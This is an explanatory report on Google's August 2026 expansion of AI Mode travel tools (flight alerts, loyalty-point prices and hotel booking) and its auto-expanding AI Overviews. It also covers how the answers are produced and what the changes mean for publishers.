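# Google's August 2026 expansion of AI Mode and AI Overviews in Search

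## What are AI Overviews and AI Mode, and how does Google produce them?

In late August 2026, Google changed two Search features that answer questions with AI-written text. In *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, Byers announced that AI Mode, Google's conversational search, could now track flight prices, show prices in loyalty points or miles, and book hotels. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site for advertisers, dated the announcement to 27 August and noted that hotel booking began in the United States only. A day later, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* (2026) reported that Google had confirmed a change to AI Overviews, the AI summaries on its ordinary results page. They now open at full length for some queries, which pushes the usual links well down the page.

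### The results page from top to bottom

For some queries, a Google results page opens with an AI Overview, a summary that an AI model writes for that search, with links to websites. Google describes it as a "quick snapshot" of the main information on a topic. Before August, the summary normally showed only its opening lines, and the searcher clicked "Show more" to read the rest. An expanded AI Overview opens at full length without that click and comes with a follow-up box, marked "Ask anything", that leads into AI Mode.

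Sponsored results, which advertisers pay for, usually come next, though Google also places some above or inside the AI Overview. The organic results follow. Google's ranking systems pick these unpaid links from its index, the catalogue of web pages it has collected, and people in the search industry still call them the ten blue links. A publisher, meaning any site that makes its money by producing content (a newspaper, a dictionary, a review site), has traditionally depended on them for its readers from Google. When a searcher reads the summary and clicks no link, people in the industry call it a zero-click search.

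Searchers cannot turn off AI Overviews. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a core feature of Search, like the knowledge panels that show facts about a person or place. After running a search, searchers can instead select the Web filter to see only text links.

### How AI Mode differs

AI Mode has its own tab in Search and its own web address. It gives an AI answer instead of a list of links, and the searcher can ask follow-up questions. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025) traces the product to heavy users who wanted AI answers for more of their searches than AI Overviews covered. AI Mode therefore answers far more questions than AI Overviews, and more complicated ones. It accepts speech and images as well as typed text.

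AI Mode also keeps track of the conversation. In Google's example, a person asks it to compare cats and dogs and then asks which one lives longer, and the second answer is still about cats and dogs. AI Mode uses more advanced models and methods than AI Overviews, so the same question can produce different text and links in each, and a site cited in one may be missing from the other.

The Gemini app, Google's stand-alone chatbot and rival to ChatGPT, is outside Search, and Google counts its users separately from those of AI Overviews and AI Mode. The names cause some confusion because all three products run on models called Gemini.

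### How an answer comes about

Google's *A new era for AI Search*, which announced the May 2026 redesign, gives the example of a request for a private karaoke room for six people on a Friday night, at a place that serves food late. The request includes several conditions, and some of the facts it depends on change by the hour. The steps below follow Google's own description. Outsiders can compare questions with answers, but they have little means of checking what happens in between.

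Google's systems first estimate whether an AI answer is worth showing. An AI Overview has to add something to the ordinary results, and Google has to have high confidence in its quality. The typical case is a question whose answer is spread across many sources, and the karaoke request looks like one. Google tries to keep AI Overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and it may omit them for breaking news, where a summary can become outdated within minutes. It also tries to avoid showing them for what it calls data voids, searches so unusual or nonsensical that the web has little good material on them. Google gives no numbers for these conditions, so publishers cannot use them to predict which queries will produce a summary. Outside researchers have had to run or record searches to measure how often summaries appear.

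Google shows an AI answer more readily in AI Mode, where the searcher has already asked for one. It still shows a list of links instead when it lacks confidence in the response, which it says is more likely with current events, or when the wording of the search suggests that the person may be at risk of self-harm.

Next, Google runs several related searches at the same time, covering different parts of the question and different data sources, a technique it calls query fan-out. For the karaoke room, it might run separate searches for venues with private rooms, room sizes, kitchens that stay open late and free slots on Friday, though this list is a guess at how the technique would apply. In March 2025, Google described fan-out only in connection with AI Mode. By November 2026, Robby Stein, the vice president of product for Google Search, was using the term for Search in general, in remarks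 that appear in Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026).

Google has run more of these hidden searches as its models have improved. When it brought Gemini 3 into Search, it said the model's better understanding of questions allowed fan-out to run even more searches and find pages it had previously missed. Stein made a similar claim about the latest upgrade, promising "a broader range of helpful links than before". A page can now enter an answer by matching a search the user never typed, so its organic ranking for the typed query is a weaker guide to whether it will appear in the AI answer.

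For these searches, AI Overviews rely on the ranking systems and spam filters that Google built for ordinary Search. Google says it designed AI Overviews to present only information that high-quality web results support. AI Mode adds live information and Google's own data, including the Knowledge Graph (a large database of facts about people, places and things) and shopping data on billions of products. In the karaoke example, this helps with current prices and availability, which an article about the best karaoke bars in town could not reliably supply. The models can also look up more pages while writing the response.

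Customised versions of Gemini, Google's family of large language models, write the text. Large language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Google trained the model for AI Mode with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, in this case statements that were supported by the retrieved material and likely to be accurate. Google also holds sources to a higher standard for what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where bad information could do real damage. For many of these queries, the AI Overview advises the reader to consult an expert or verify the information.

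How well this works is disputed, and Google's own statements differ. In the 2025 account, Google wrote that AI Overviews generally do not "hallucinate", or confidently present invented facts, in the way that other products built on language models might, but it gave no error rate. On its help page, Google acknowledges that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

Some weaknesses come from the question or the web and would remain even if the model reproduced its sources accurately. Google warns that asking why an iguana is a good pet can produce a different answer from asking why it isn't. If most web pages on a subject favor one view, the answer may favor it too. Ordinary search results have the same fault, but it is harder to notice in a single fluent text than in a list of separate, named sites.

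Finally, Google adds links. In an AI Overview, these lead to pages that support the summary. For AI Mode, Google has trained the model to judge when a link would be useful, for instance when the person probably wants to finish a task on another site, such as buying tickets. Google describes the links as supporting or accompanying the text, which does not guarantee a link to every site whose content went into the answer.

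For the karaoke room, AI Mode would return options with prices and free times, and direct links to book with whichever provider the searcher prefers. If the searcher then asks about Saturday, AI Mode should still look for a room for six with a kitchen open late. Google acknowledges that AI Mode sometimes gets this wrong, either by losing the context after several questions or by carrying over details that no longer apply. In Google's May example, the searcher still completed the transaction with the provider. PPC Land reported that the August hotel feature moved that step into AI Mode, with payment through Google Pay.

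### The models behind the answers

Google replaces these models often. *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) announced on 12 November 2026 that the model was coming to Search worldwide. *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026) reports that it became the default in AI Mode for all users, and that Google also uses it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews. Google says that Hydrogen is better at handling multi-part questions, confusing typos and very specific requests, and that its answers contain more images and comparison tables.

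It is less certain which model writes AI Overviews for simpler questions. Google made Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews in January 2026 but may have replaced it since. Google had earlier described a system that sends difficult questions to its strongest model and simple ones to faster models, so two people searching on the same day may get answers from different models. *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google gave AI Pro and Ultra subscribers a newer model in AI Mode in early December. Google also lists Gemini 4 Carbon as its new frontier model in Search, for the toughest tasks.

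Google launched AI Mode in March 2025 on a version of Gemini 2.0, changed the default model to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, and changed it again in November. Studies of answer quality from 2025 therefore tested models that are no longer the default. Findings about where summaries appear on the page, or how people behave after reading them, should remain relevant for longer.

### From the 2024 launch to one joined product

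Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, after trials in Search Labs, its programme for experimental features. Google said more than a billion people were using them by March 2025. That month it opened AI Mode as an opt-in Labs experiment, starting with subscribers to a paid plan, and in May 2025 it released AI Mode to everyone in the United States. By October 2025 AI Mode was available in more than 200 countries and territories.

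At first, AI Overviews and AI Mode were separate, and searchers had to choose AI Mode deliberately. Google began to join them on 27 January 2026, when it announced that people could ask a follow-up question directly from an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode (PPC Land, 2026). Google's *Just ask anything* attributes the change to the company's own tests, in which people preferred an experience that flowed naturally into a conversation. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bad News* (2026) criticised the change and predicted fewer clicks for websites. It reported that clicking "Show more" opened a new screen over the search results, where asking a follow-up question led into AI Mode, and that searchers had to find a small X in the corner to return to the results. In August, Google took the integration further by showing the follow-up box for some queries without requiring a click on "Show more".

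The broader redesign came on 19 May 2026 at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. Google called its new search box the biggest upgrade to the box in more than 25 years. The box expands to fit long questions, suggests ways to word them, and accepts images, files, videos and open browser tabs as well as text. Google said that people would continue to get a range of results. It also announced agents, which are programs that monitor the web for a user and send updates, such as when a flat that meets their requirements becomes available. Google also announced broader help with bookings, using a karaoke room as its example.

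The French launch followed in July 2026. That month Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that Google had recently combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into "one seamless Search experience". Google and others in the industry still use both names, but there was already little separation between an ordinary search and a conversation with AI Mode before the August changes.

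### How many people use them

The latest count for AI Overviews is more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Fortune (2026) reported that Google gave this figure at the May conference, and EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026), published in October, dates it to June. The latest count for AI Mode is more than one billion monthly active users, which Pichai gave on 22 July in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Both figures predate the August changes. Alphabet reported a new total for the Gemini app with its next results on 28 October, but the table of AI usage figures in Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) has no newer number for either search product.

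Google said in May that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. Over a full year, that would mean at least a sixteenfold rise, though Google did not give the starting number. Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report* gives an earlier figure of 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, but a daily count is not directly comparable with the monthly figure of one billion.

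The two products' user totals also measure different things. AI Overviews appear automatically, so their 2.5 billion users reflect how many people search with Google more than how many want a summary. In 2025, people had to open AI Mode themselves. Since January 2026, asking a follow-up question under an AI Overview has also taken them there, so some of AI Mode's one billion users may not have chosen to open it.

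## What can AI Mode do for a traveller, and how does a hotel booking go through?

Before August 2026, AI Mode could already compare flights and hotels and draw up an itinerary. The three features Google added on 27 August help travellers wait for a cheaper fare, check a trip's price in points, and pay for a hotel room. Travellers can pay for the room inside Google, but they still buy flights and redeem points on another company's site.

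### The travel tools that came first

Google laid much of the groundwork in November 2025, when *New ways to plan travel with AI in Search* (Farago, 2025) announced travel plans in Canvas, a side panel that holds a plan while the conversation continues. The user describes a trip and selects "Create Canvas", and AI Mode fills the panel with live flight and hotel data, photos and reviews from Google Maps, and material from other websites. The user can change the plan with follow-up questions, for instance by swapping in a hotel closer to brunch but farther from the hiking trails. At first this worked only on desktop computers in the United States, for people who had joined the AI Mode experiment in Labs.

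Flight Deals, a tool in Google Flights, suits people who are flexible about where and when they go. They describe the trip in ordinary words, and the tool looks for the cheapest matching flights. Google tried it in the United States, Canada and India before extending it to more than 200 countries and territories that November.

Restaurant booking is the closest precedent for the hotel feature. AI Mode searches several reservation platforms for tables that fit the request, lists those available, and links to a service such as OpenTable or Resy, where the diner completes the reservation. Restaurant booking became available to all AI Mode users in the United States in November 2025. *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search* (Clemence, 2026) announced the British version in April, and PPC Land says that version began with eight reservation platforms.

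AI Mode can also connect to some outside apps. Sood (2026), in *Google is turning AI Mode into an all-in-one travel agent*, describes this as a recent addition for trip planning but does not name the apps.

Farago also promised that people would later be able to finish booking flights and hotels in AI Mode itself. Hotel booking arrived nine months later, but flight booking is not yet available.

### Flight price alerts

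The traveller tells AI Mode where and when they want to fly, and it lists options with current prices from more than 300 airlines and travel sites. If the fares are too high, the traveller can type something like "track these flight prices for me" and confirm. Google then sends an email if prices change for that destination and those dates. To buy a ticket, the traveller goes to the airline's website or a booking site.

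Google Flights has offered the same alerts for years through a "Track prices" switch, but people can now ask for one during a conversation. Google Flights already had more than 300 partners in August 2025, according to PPC Land. Google offers hotel price alerts separately. Its summer travel guide describes a switch on the hotel search page, available worldwide to signed-in users in English and Spanish.

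Fares can change within the hour, so the age of a price matters. The travel blog Packs Light asked Google's Search team about this, and the team replied that AI Mode should qualify its prices with phrases such as "as of 5 minutes ago" or advise checking the website. This reply describes how AI Mode is supposed to behave, and it comes from a blogger whom Google had flown to New York in April, with 25 other travel creators, to give feedback on these features. The blog also suggests asking for an alert when a fare falls below $200, but AI Mode may not accept a price limit, since Byers described only an email when prices change.

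The alerts work in more than 180 countries and territories, everywhere AI Mode is available except the EEA (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). That exclusion probably explains why the number is lower than the 200-plus for AI Mode itself.

### Prices in points or miles

A traveller who wants to use rewards for a trip names the loyalty programme in the request. In Google's example, the traveller asks for nonstop flights from Atlanta to Miami on American Airlines miles, leaving on 9 October and returning on 12 October. AI Mode lists matching flights with the number of miles each one requires. It does the same for hotels, so someone with Hilton points can see how many a weekend in Chicago would require.

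Google gets these figures directly from the airlines and hotel groups. Travellers have usually had to look for them on each programme's site, or on specialist calculators and forums. Travellers follow a link and redeem the points on the partner's site, not in AI Mode. Byers described no connection to the traveller's loyalty account, so people presumably still have to check their own balance.

The feature launched with five partners, counting Alaska and Hawaiian Airlines as one, and Google promised five more "in the coming weeks". Hotel Dive identifies the Hilton and Choice programmes as Hilton Honors and Choice Privileges. The table shows which companies Google named for hotel booking and which for points.

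| Companies | Hotel booking in AI Mode (US only) | Prices in points or miles |
|---|---|---|
| Booking.com, Expedia, Hotels.com, Priceline, Trip.com | Yes | Not announced |
| Choice Hotels International, Hilton, Wyndham Hotels & Resorts | Yes | At launch |
| IHG Hotels & Resorts, Marriott International | Yes | Not announced |
| Accor, Hyatt | Not announced | To follow |
| Alaska Airlines / Hawaiian Airlines, American Airlines | Not applicable | At launch |
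| Flying Blue (Air France-KLM), LATAM Airlines, Lufthansa Group | Not applicable | To follow |

Google's list does not include some large loyalty programmes, such as those of United, Delta, Marriott and IHG. Packs Light suggests asking AI Mode for prices in these programmes' miles or points. AI Mode may answer, but Google has not announced that it gets data directly from any of the four.

Google says the feature is available globally, but notes in a footnote that some of what is shown in the announcement will not be available to users in the European Economic Area. It does not specify which parts.

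### A hotel booking from request to confirmation

In an example from Sood's article, a traveller wants a hotel close to downtown, with strong reviews and free breakfast, for less than $200 a night. The steps below follow Google's account, mainly Byers's announcement and interview with PhocusWire, a travel technology news site.

The traveller has to be in the United States, use English and be signed in to a Google account. During the test before the launch, Google also required a US address and a payment method saved in Google Pay, according to *Google Confirms Agentic Hotel Booking Is Now in Testing*, Emily Souydalay's 2026 post for the marketing agency Propellic. Byers mentioned neither condition at launch, so it is unclear whether Google kept them.

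AI Mode shows a visual list of hotels with guest reviews and the main points of comparison. In a Google example that Search Engine Journal reproduced, the hotels for a trip to New Orleans also appear on a map.

After choosing a hotel, the traveller asks AI Mode to help with the booking and gets a list of sellers, which may include the hotel's chain and one or more online travel agencies. A "Continue on Google" option appears beside each seller that has connected its systems to Google's checkout. For other sellers, AI Mode shows links to their own sites. The traveller chooses the seller, and Google told PhocusWire when it previewed the feature in November 2025 that it would not choose one for the user.

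"Continue on Google" opens a short checkout, where the traveller picks a room type, reviews details such as the cancellation policy, and pays with Google Pay. People in the industry call this "agentic" booking, meaning the AI carries out tasks as well as answering questions. AI Mode finds and compares the hotels, but the traveller still chooses the hotel, the seller and the room and approves the payment.

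The seller is the merchant of record, the company that legally makes the sale. It takes the payment, sends the confirmation, and handles changes and cancellations. Google is not a party to the transaction, so a guest with a booking problem contacts the seller. For a Marriott room, the seller could be Expedia or Marriott itself, depending on whose offer the guest chose. Google can show both offers side by side, so travellers should check the seller's name before they pay.

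Byers told PhocusWire that the seller receives only the data relevant to that booking. Google does not pass on the traveller's earlier searches or the rest of the conversation.

This division of work may change. Byers indicated to PhocusWire that the seller would be the merchant of record and provide customer service for now, and that Google saw promise in helping with more of the journey. Google had earlier said, though, that it had no intention of becoming an online travel agency, according to Skift's *Google Clarifies Its Agentic AI Booking Plans*.

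Google has run a similar checkout before, called "Book on Google", which let people reserve hotel rooms on a form that Google hosted and then passed to the seller. Google called itself an intermediary on the feature's help page, and signed-in users could pay with details stored in their Google account. *Google was never going to save you*, an opinion piece in Hospitality Today, dates the launch to 2015 and the closure to May 2022, when Google cited low use. The August checkout handles the sale in much the same way, but it follows a conversation in which AI Mode has helped the traveller narrow down the choice.

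### How AI Mode chooses and orders the hotels

Google has disclosed little about how AI Mode ranks hotels. Byers told PhocusWire that it ranks them the way Google has ranked traditional search results, starting with what the user asked for and then using "a variety of factors", which Byers did not name. Advertising does not affect the ranking, and partners cannot pay for a better position. Byers did not rule out ads later and said Google would experiment in that area.

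A hotelier cannot tell from this how much price, location or guest reviews affect the ranking. Google also has not said whether a hotel ranks higher when one of its sellers offers "Continue on Google". PPC Land lists other details missing from the announcement, including any commission on these bookings and how they will appear in advertisers' reports.

Byers's assurance about paid placement also does not cover how Google presents the different sellers of the same room, which affects what the guest pays and whom they deal with afterwards. The most detailed sighting of the feature since August suggests that this presentation deserves attention.

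### What has happened since August

*Google Hotel Search Listings With Continue On Google To Book* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 19 November that the feature seemed to be spreading from AI Mode into ordinary Google searches. Hotel listings there now had a "Continue on Google" button that took the searcher into AI Mode to book. Schwartz could not see the button and relied on screenshots from a user, Lluc B. Penycate.

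According to Penycate, a pop-up promoting Expedia's "Continue on Google" offer at $170 covered the hotel's own website, which was charging $158. A guest who accepted the first offer they saw would have paid $12 more and bought from Expedia instead of the hotel. Schwartz objected that searchers do not see all the rates. The example is only one user's experience, possibly of a design Google was testing, and Penycate did not say whether the two prices were for the same room and cancellation terms.

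Earlier in 2026, Google appeared to be moving the other way. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode With Direct Hotel Booking Links Inside Responses* reported on a screenshot of AI Mode linking to hotels' official websites alongside online travel agencies. That too may have been a test, as Search Engine Roundtable could not reproduce it.

Penycate's screenshots are evidence that Expedia's booking option was live by mid-November. For the other nine partners, there is only Google's August statement that booking would become available "over the coming weeks". PhocusWire described the feature as officially launched with all ten, but Google gave no date for any of them. Google has not publicly confirmed that the second group of loyalty programmes has joined. Hotel booking does not appear to have reached a second country or language. No reporter seems to have published an account of a complete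 booking, so it is unknown how well the checkout works, especially when a guest needs a refund.

Google wants to run hotel bookings in AI Mode on the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard that lets AI agents find products and complete purchases in sellers' systems. Google announced it in January 2026 with retailers and shopping platforms including Walmart and Shopify. At the August launch, Byers said the hotel partners were using a mix of connections and that Google would rely on UCP as it added more. Southern (2026), in *Google Plans To Adopt UCP Draft Spec For AI Mode Hotel Booking*, reported on 28 September that a draft of the hotel standard was out and that Google would adopt it over the coming months.

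The standard matters most to independent hotels. For now, they can join Google's checkout only through an online travel agency that sells their rooms and charges them a commission. On its page for the hotel version of UCP, Google invites hotels to join a waitlist and says they will remain merchant of record. Amadeus, a large supplier of travel technology, told Skift it was working with Google as the first partner of its kind on the hotel version. Many hotels already depend on such suppliers for their booking systems, so the partnership could let them join without building a connection themselves.

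Tools like this show little sign yet of having changed how people book. Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, said in early November that AI agents had not changed customers' booking decisions but might help with inspiration and planning, according to EconoTimes' *Expedia CEO Says AI Agents Have Yet to Change Booking Habits* (2026). Gorin was speaking about AI agents in general, ten weeks after a gradual launch, and Expedia has an interest in people booking through its own site.

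### Why travellers still buy flights elsewhere

Google has not explained why hotel booking came before flight booking. Byers told PhocusWire in August only that the company was "still actively thinking about and looking at flight booking for the future". PPC Land attributes the order to fraud controls, complex fares and the economics of airline distribution.

In Travel News' *AI bookings face flight hurdle*, Lasse Vinther, who runs the technology firm Automation Architects, explains why flights are hard for AI systems to book. Fares and seat availability change in real time. Each ticket comes with rules, and bundles and extras such as bags vary by market and sales channel. Airlines also distribute flights through several systems that do not work well together: the older reservation networks that travel agents use, and a newer data standard called NDC, which airlines have not applied uniformly.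 An AI system has to reconcile all of this before it can offer a price that will still be valid at payment.

Flight buyers also have to enter more information than hotel buyers. An earlier version of "Book on Google", which let people book some flights on Google's own pages, asked for the passenger's name, gender and date of birth, according to Google's help page. The hotel checkout that Byers described needs little more than a room type and a payment.

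The consulting firm Bain tested whether AI tools could book with several large European and North American airlines and two online travel agencies. It used agency plug-ins, agents that operate a web browser, and links generated by an AI model. No tool reliably reached the payment page, which was all Bain required for a success. Some browser agents got stuck on date pickers or fare selectors for 10 to 20 minutes before sending the user to a travel agency or price comparison site. Security checks such as CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) and two-factor authentication often stopped them, as did the choice of extras and session timeouts. The tools did better on the travel agencies' sites than on the airlines' own.

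PPC Land cites its own January article for its reasons, but the analysis in that article gives different ones. The article summarises work by the researchers Alex Imas and Andrey Fradkin, who argue that travel sites are designed for human visitors and, for example, reveal some prices only after a click. Many sites also ban robots in their terms of service, and a US appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that continued access after an explicit ban was unauthorised under federal computer fraud law. Sites that earn money from advertising have another reason to keep agents out, because an agent can ignore the sponsored results.

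Bain's findings and the researchers' argument both concern agents that use a website without an arrangement with the site's owner. They help explain why Google signed up ten hotel partners instead of sending an agent to any hotel's website. They explain the missing flights less well, because airlines could connect to Google's checkout in the same way, and some did under "Book on Google". The difficulties Vinther describes would remain even with a direct connection, so they are the more likely cause.

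The volume of automated searches also burdens airlines. The flight data company OAG estimates in *AI IN AVIATION* that by 2005 airlines were handling 100 to 200 searches for each ticket sold, and that price comparison sites then raised the figure about tenfold. Vinther expects airlines' own sales channels to struggle as AI systems add millions more searches. But AI Mode already looks up fares, so this load cannot explain why Google doesn't take the payment too.

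Vinther expects AI to make its first flight purchases by about the end of 2027. These would be for simple point-to-point routes in markets where people trust the technology, with a cap on what the AI may spend.

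## When does an AI Overview open in full, and what does the searcher see?

Google opens an AI Overview in full when its systems determine that this would help with the topic, but it has not explained how they determine this. Reporters have run searches to find out, and definitions are the only kind of query they have repeatedly found to open in full. Looking up a word is therefore the simplest way to see the change.

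### A definition search before and after

For a search such as "define expandable", Google's older layout showed a collapsed summary above the ordinary results. Clicking "Show more" normally brought up more text and a carousel of cards linking to the cited pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Test*.

In the new layout, the whole answer and the "Ask anything" box appear above the list of links. Someone who only wants a dictionary's website now has to scroll past text they did not ask to see. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default*, used this search as an example and found that the AI Overview filled the entire visible part of the page.

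Nobody seems to have measured how far a searcher must scroll to get past an expanded AI Overview. Reporters have described the distance only in general terms, such as "a lot of scrolling" in The Verge's *Google further buries search results under AI mode*. It depends on the device, since an answer that fills a laptop screen may leave room for a link or two on a tall monitor.

The nearest measurement predates the August change. *AI Overviews*, a summary of a year of data by the search marketing software company BrightEdge, reports that the average AI Overview in February 2026 was taller than the visible screen. The average height had grown by about 15% in a year, and organic results started below the visible part of a standard screen. A summary that stops after a few lines is unlikely to be that tall, so BrightEdge may have measured AI Overviews at their full length. If so, its figure is a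 rough guide to how expansion affects the page. If it measured them collapsed, many searchers already had to scroll to reach the first organic result, and expansion moved that result further down.

An expanded AI Overview shows some links sooner, because searchers no longer have to click "Show more" to reach those later in the answer. Google has also changed the links themselves since August. On 15 October, *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources. *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that this meant more inline links, which sit within the text of the answer, along with thumbnails and carousels.

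An AI Overview can have more links and still place the first one further down. On 24 November, Schwartz (2026), in *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer*, reported new data showing that the first inline link appeared in the first third of the answer only about half the time, down from more than 75% a few months earlier. When a long answer fills the screen, a first link below that third may be out of sight until the searcher scrolls.

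### How the change came to light

Google did not announce the expansion. Chris Long, co-founder of Nectiv, an agency that helps websites rank in search results, posted about it on X on 27 August, the day Google announced hotel booking in AI Mode. When Long searched for "algorithmic", the follow-up box appeared without a click. Long told others in the industry that this was how "Google continues to push AI Mode as the default search experience".

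The next day, Search Engine Roundtable reproduced the behaviour and published Google's confirmation. Its editor, Barry Schwartz, also covered the story for a second trade site in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (Schwartz, 2026), which described the result as an AI Mode type of experience inside the main Search page. The Verge covered the story the same day and received the same statement from Google. PinMeTo, a company that sells software for managing business listings, summarised The Verge's report in *Google auto-expands AI Overviews, burying organic links* and identified the spokesperson as Jennifer Kutz.

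Two more technology sites covered the change on 31 August. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, tried a range of definition searches on a computer and a phone. Schoon (2026), in *Google is making AI Overviews even bigger on some search queries*, described the change as widely applied by then, whereas Search Engine Roundtable had called it a test. Google did not make clear in its statement whether it was a test or a finished feature.

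### What Google says about it

According to the statement, AI Overviews "may dynamically expand" for some queries, on topics where Google's systems determine that this is "most useful for people". Google added that, in its research, people who saw the expanded Overviews found Search more helpful and engaged "deeper in follow-up exploration".

Robby Stein of Google Search also replied to Schwartz in August, writing that AI Overviews expand only for such topics and that Google would keep refining the feature in response to feedback. Google could therefore widen or narrow the range of topics without announcing it.

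According to both Stein and Search Engine Roundtable, Google cancels the expansion if the searcher has already begun scrolling towards the content below the AI Overview. This keeps searchers from losing their place, since the expansion could push the text they are reading down the page.

The limit also suggests that the page first loads with a short summary above the links, and that the summary then opens and pushes the links down. Google would have nothing to cancel if the page always loaded with the answer open. A searcher who scrolls at once would keep the older layout, while one who pauses to read the first lines would get the full answer. Two people could therefore run the same search and see different pages, even if Google's systems had made the same decision about the topic.

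### Do all definitions expand?

The reports from August and November do not fully agree. On 31 August, Kerns wrote that asking Google to define anything on a computer produced an expanded AI Overview, and that many of these filled the whole browser window. Schoon wrote the same day that AI Overviews consistently expanded for definitions and took up the entire screen. Both accounts suggest that Google was already expanding AI Overviews for definitions as a rule.

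On 11 November, however, Schwartz reported as news that Google was "now" expanding AI Overviews for all definition searches, after expanding some since August depending on the query. The report came from a post by Glenn Gabe, another search specialist, who gave two examples and thought the behaviour was "newish... and maybe very new". Gabe had checked saved snapshots of results pages, and in recent ones the AI Overviews for definitions were collapsed or missing.

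Gabe's snapshots are the strongest evidence that definitions did not all expand throughout the autumn. Google may have expanded them in August, stopped for some or all users, and then started again, which would be consistent with Stein's remark about constant testing and tuning. Google may also have introduced the change gradually, so that Kerns and Schoon had it in August but Gabe got it later. The snapshots could also come from a phone or from differently worded searches, which is unclear from Gabe's post. Searches for "algorithmic" and "define expandable" both lead to a definition, but only the second includes the word "define", and Google's systems may treat them differently.

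No one has published enough tests to choose between these explanations. Several testers saw definitions expand in late August, at least one observer had saved collapsed versions from some time between then and November, and by 11 November Schwartz and Gabe were seeing them expand. The phrase "all definition searches" is Schwartz's. In his November article he quoted Stein's August reply and no newer statement from Google, so the company does not appear to have confirmed that it now expands every definition.

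Google also hasn't said why it considers definitions one of the topics where a full answer is most useful. People who look up a word often want a sentence or two, which could fit in the collapsed summary. A fuller entry might help someone who also wants examples, related words or the word's origin. Gabe was more concerned about the sites that supply definitions, and called the change a "big heads-up" for them.

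### Computers, phones and browsers

Kerns found the expansion only on a computer. On a phone, Google still returned a shortened AI Overview, and the "Ask anything" box appeared only after Kerns tapped the button to see more. This was one reporter's test on one day, but Kerns used the same search terms on both devices, so their wording is unlikely to explain the difference.

Schwartz did not mention phones in the November report, so it is unclear whether Google has since brought the expansion to them. This greatly affects the size of the change, because a feature that works only on computers doesn't reach anyone searching on a phone. Phone users would also have to scroll further to reach the links, since a small screen shows less of the answer at a time.

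The behaviour was also inconsistent on computers, varying across searches and browsers, according to PinMeTo's account of The Verge's findings. Google often releases a new feature to some users before others, which could explain the variation, as could the rule about scrolling. A single search in one browser is therefore poor evidence of whether the overview expands for a particular query. Repeating the search on several devices, and waiting a few seconds before scrolling each time, would be a better check.

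### What Google has not disclosed

Google has not published the criteria for opening an AI Overview in full. "Most useful" could depend on the subject, the wording of the query, the length of the answer, or how earlier searchers behaved. A dictionary publisher can guess from the press reports that its queries are affected, but a recipe site or a medical charity has much less evidence to judge by.

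Google has not said what share of queries expand either. In February 2026, 48% of the queries BrightEdge tracked across nine industries had an AI Overview, which suggests an upper limit because only those queries could produce an expanded one. The real share could be anywhere below that, and BrightEdge's queries may not be representative of searches in general.

Website owners cannot easily work out the share from their own data. In June, Google added a report on Search's AI features to Search Console, its free service that shows owners how their sites perform in Search, but so far only some sites have the report. It counts how often a page appeared in AI Overviews and AI Mode, by page, country, device and date. It does not separate expanded AI Overviews from collapsed ones, and it leaves out clicks.

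Google has also kept the research behind the change private. It gave no number of participants, description of the comparison or definition of "helpful". Its second finding, that people explore more through follow-ups, is also hard to interpret without those details. The new layout shows a follow-up box to people who previously had to click to find it, so follow-up questions would likely increase somewhat even if the longer answer were no better than the short one.

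Position on the page still influences what people look at. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eye movements in a laboratory as they used search pages with AI answers above the links. They found that AI answers were changing how people searched, but that people still concentrated on the top left of the results page, the "golden triangle" identified in earlier research. An expanded AI Overview takes up that area and much of the space below it. The study predates the August change, so it did not test the new layout.

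### Layouts and tools that Google generates for one search

Some AI Overviews now include a small web page that an AI model writes in response to the query, with its own layout and sometimes a working tool. Google calls this "generative UI" (user interface). On 19 August, eight days before Long's post, *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) announced that Google had begun to bring it to AI Overviews. Google has not said that the feature is connected to the expansion, but both can make an AI Overview taller.

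In Verma's example, a search for "ph scale" can bring up an interactive diagram of acidity in the AI Overview. If the searcher then asks to see citrus fruits on the scale, AI Mode builds a new version.

To build such a page, the model combines the query with material from search and image tools and writes the code that makes the page interactive. It makes each page for one prompt and does not keep it as a permanent tool. Google launched the technique in November 2025 in AI Mode and the Gemini app. In AI Mode, Google has also demonstrated a mortgage calculator that compares loan terms. Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* pointed out that sites built around calculators, converters or comparison tools could now face more direct competition.

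Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* summarises a Google paper on this feature. Participants compared responses to the same prompt, including a generated page, the top Google result, and a website that a freelance developer had made for the test. On the main set of prompts, they preferred the generated page to the top search result in 90% of comparisons. On a second set, which was closer to ordinary information searches, they chose the generated page 73.5% of the time and the search result 19%.

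Participants preferred the freelancers' sites in 50% of comparisons and the generated pages in 35.3%, and were neutral in the rest. Google had paid only $100 to $130 for each site, for about three to five hours of work.

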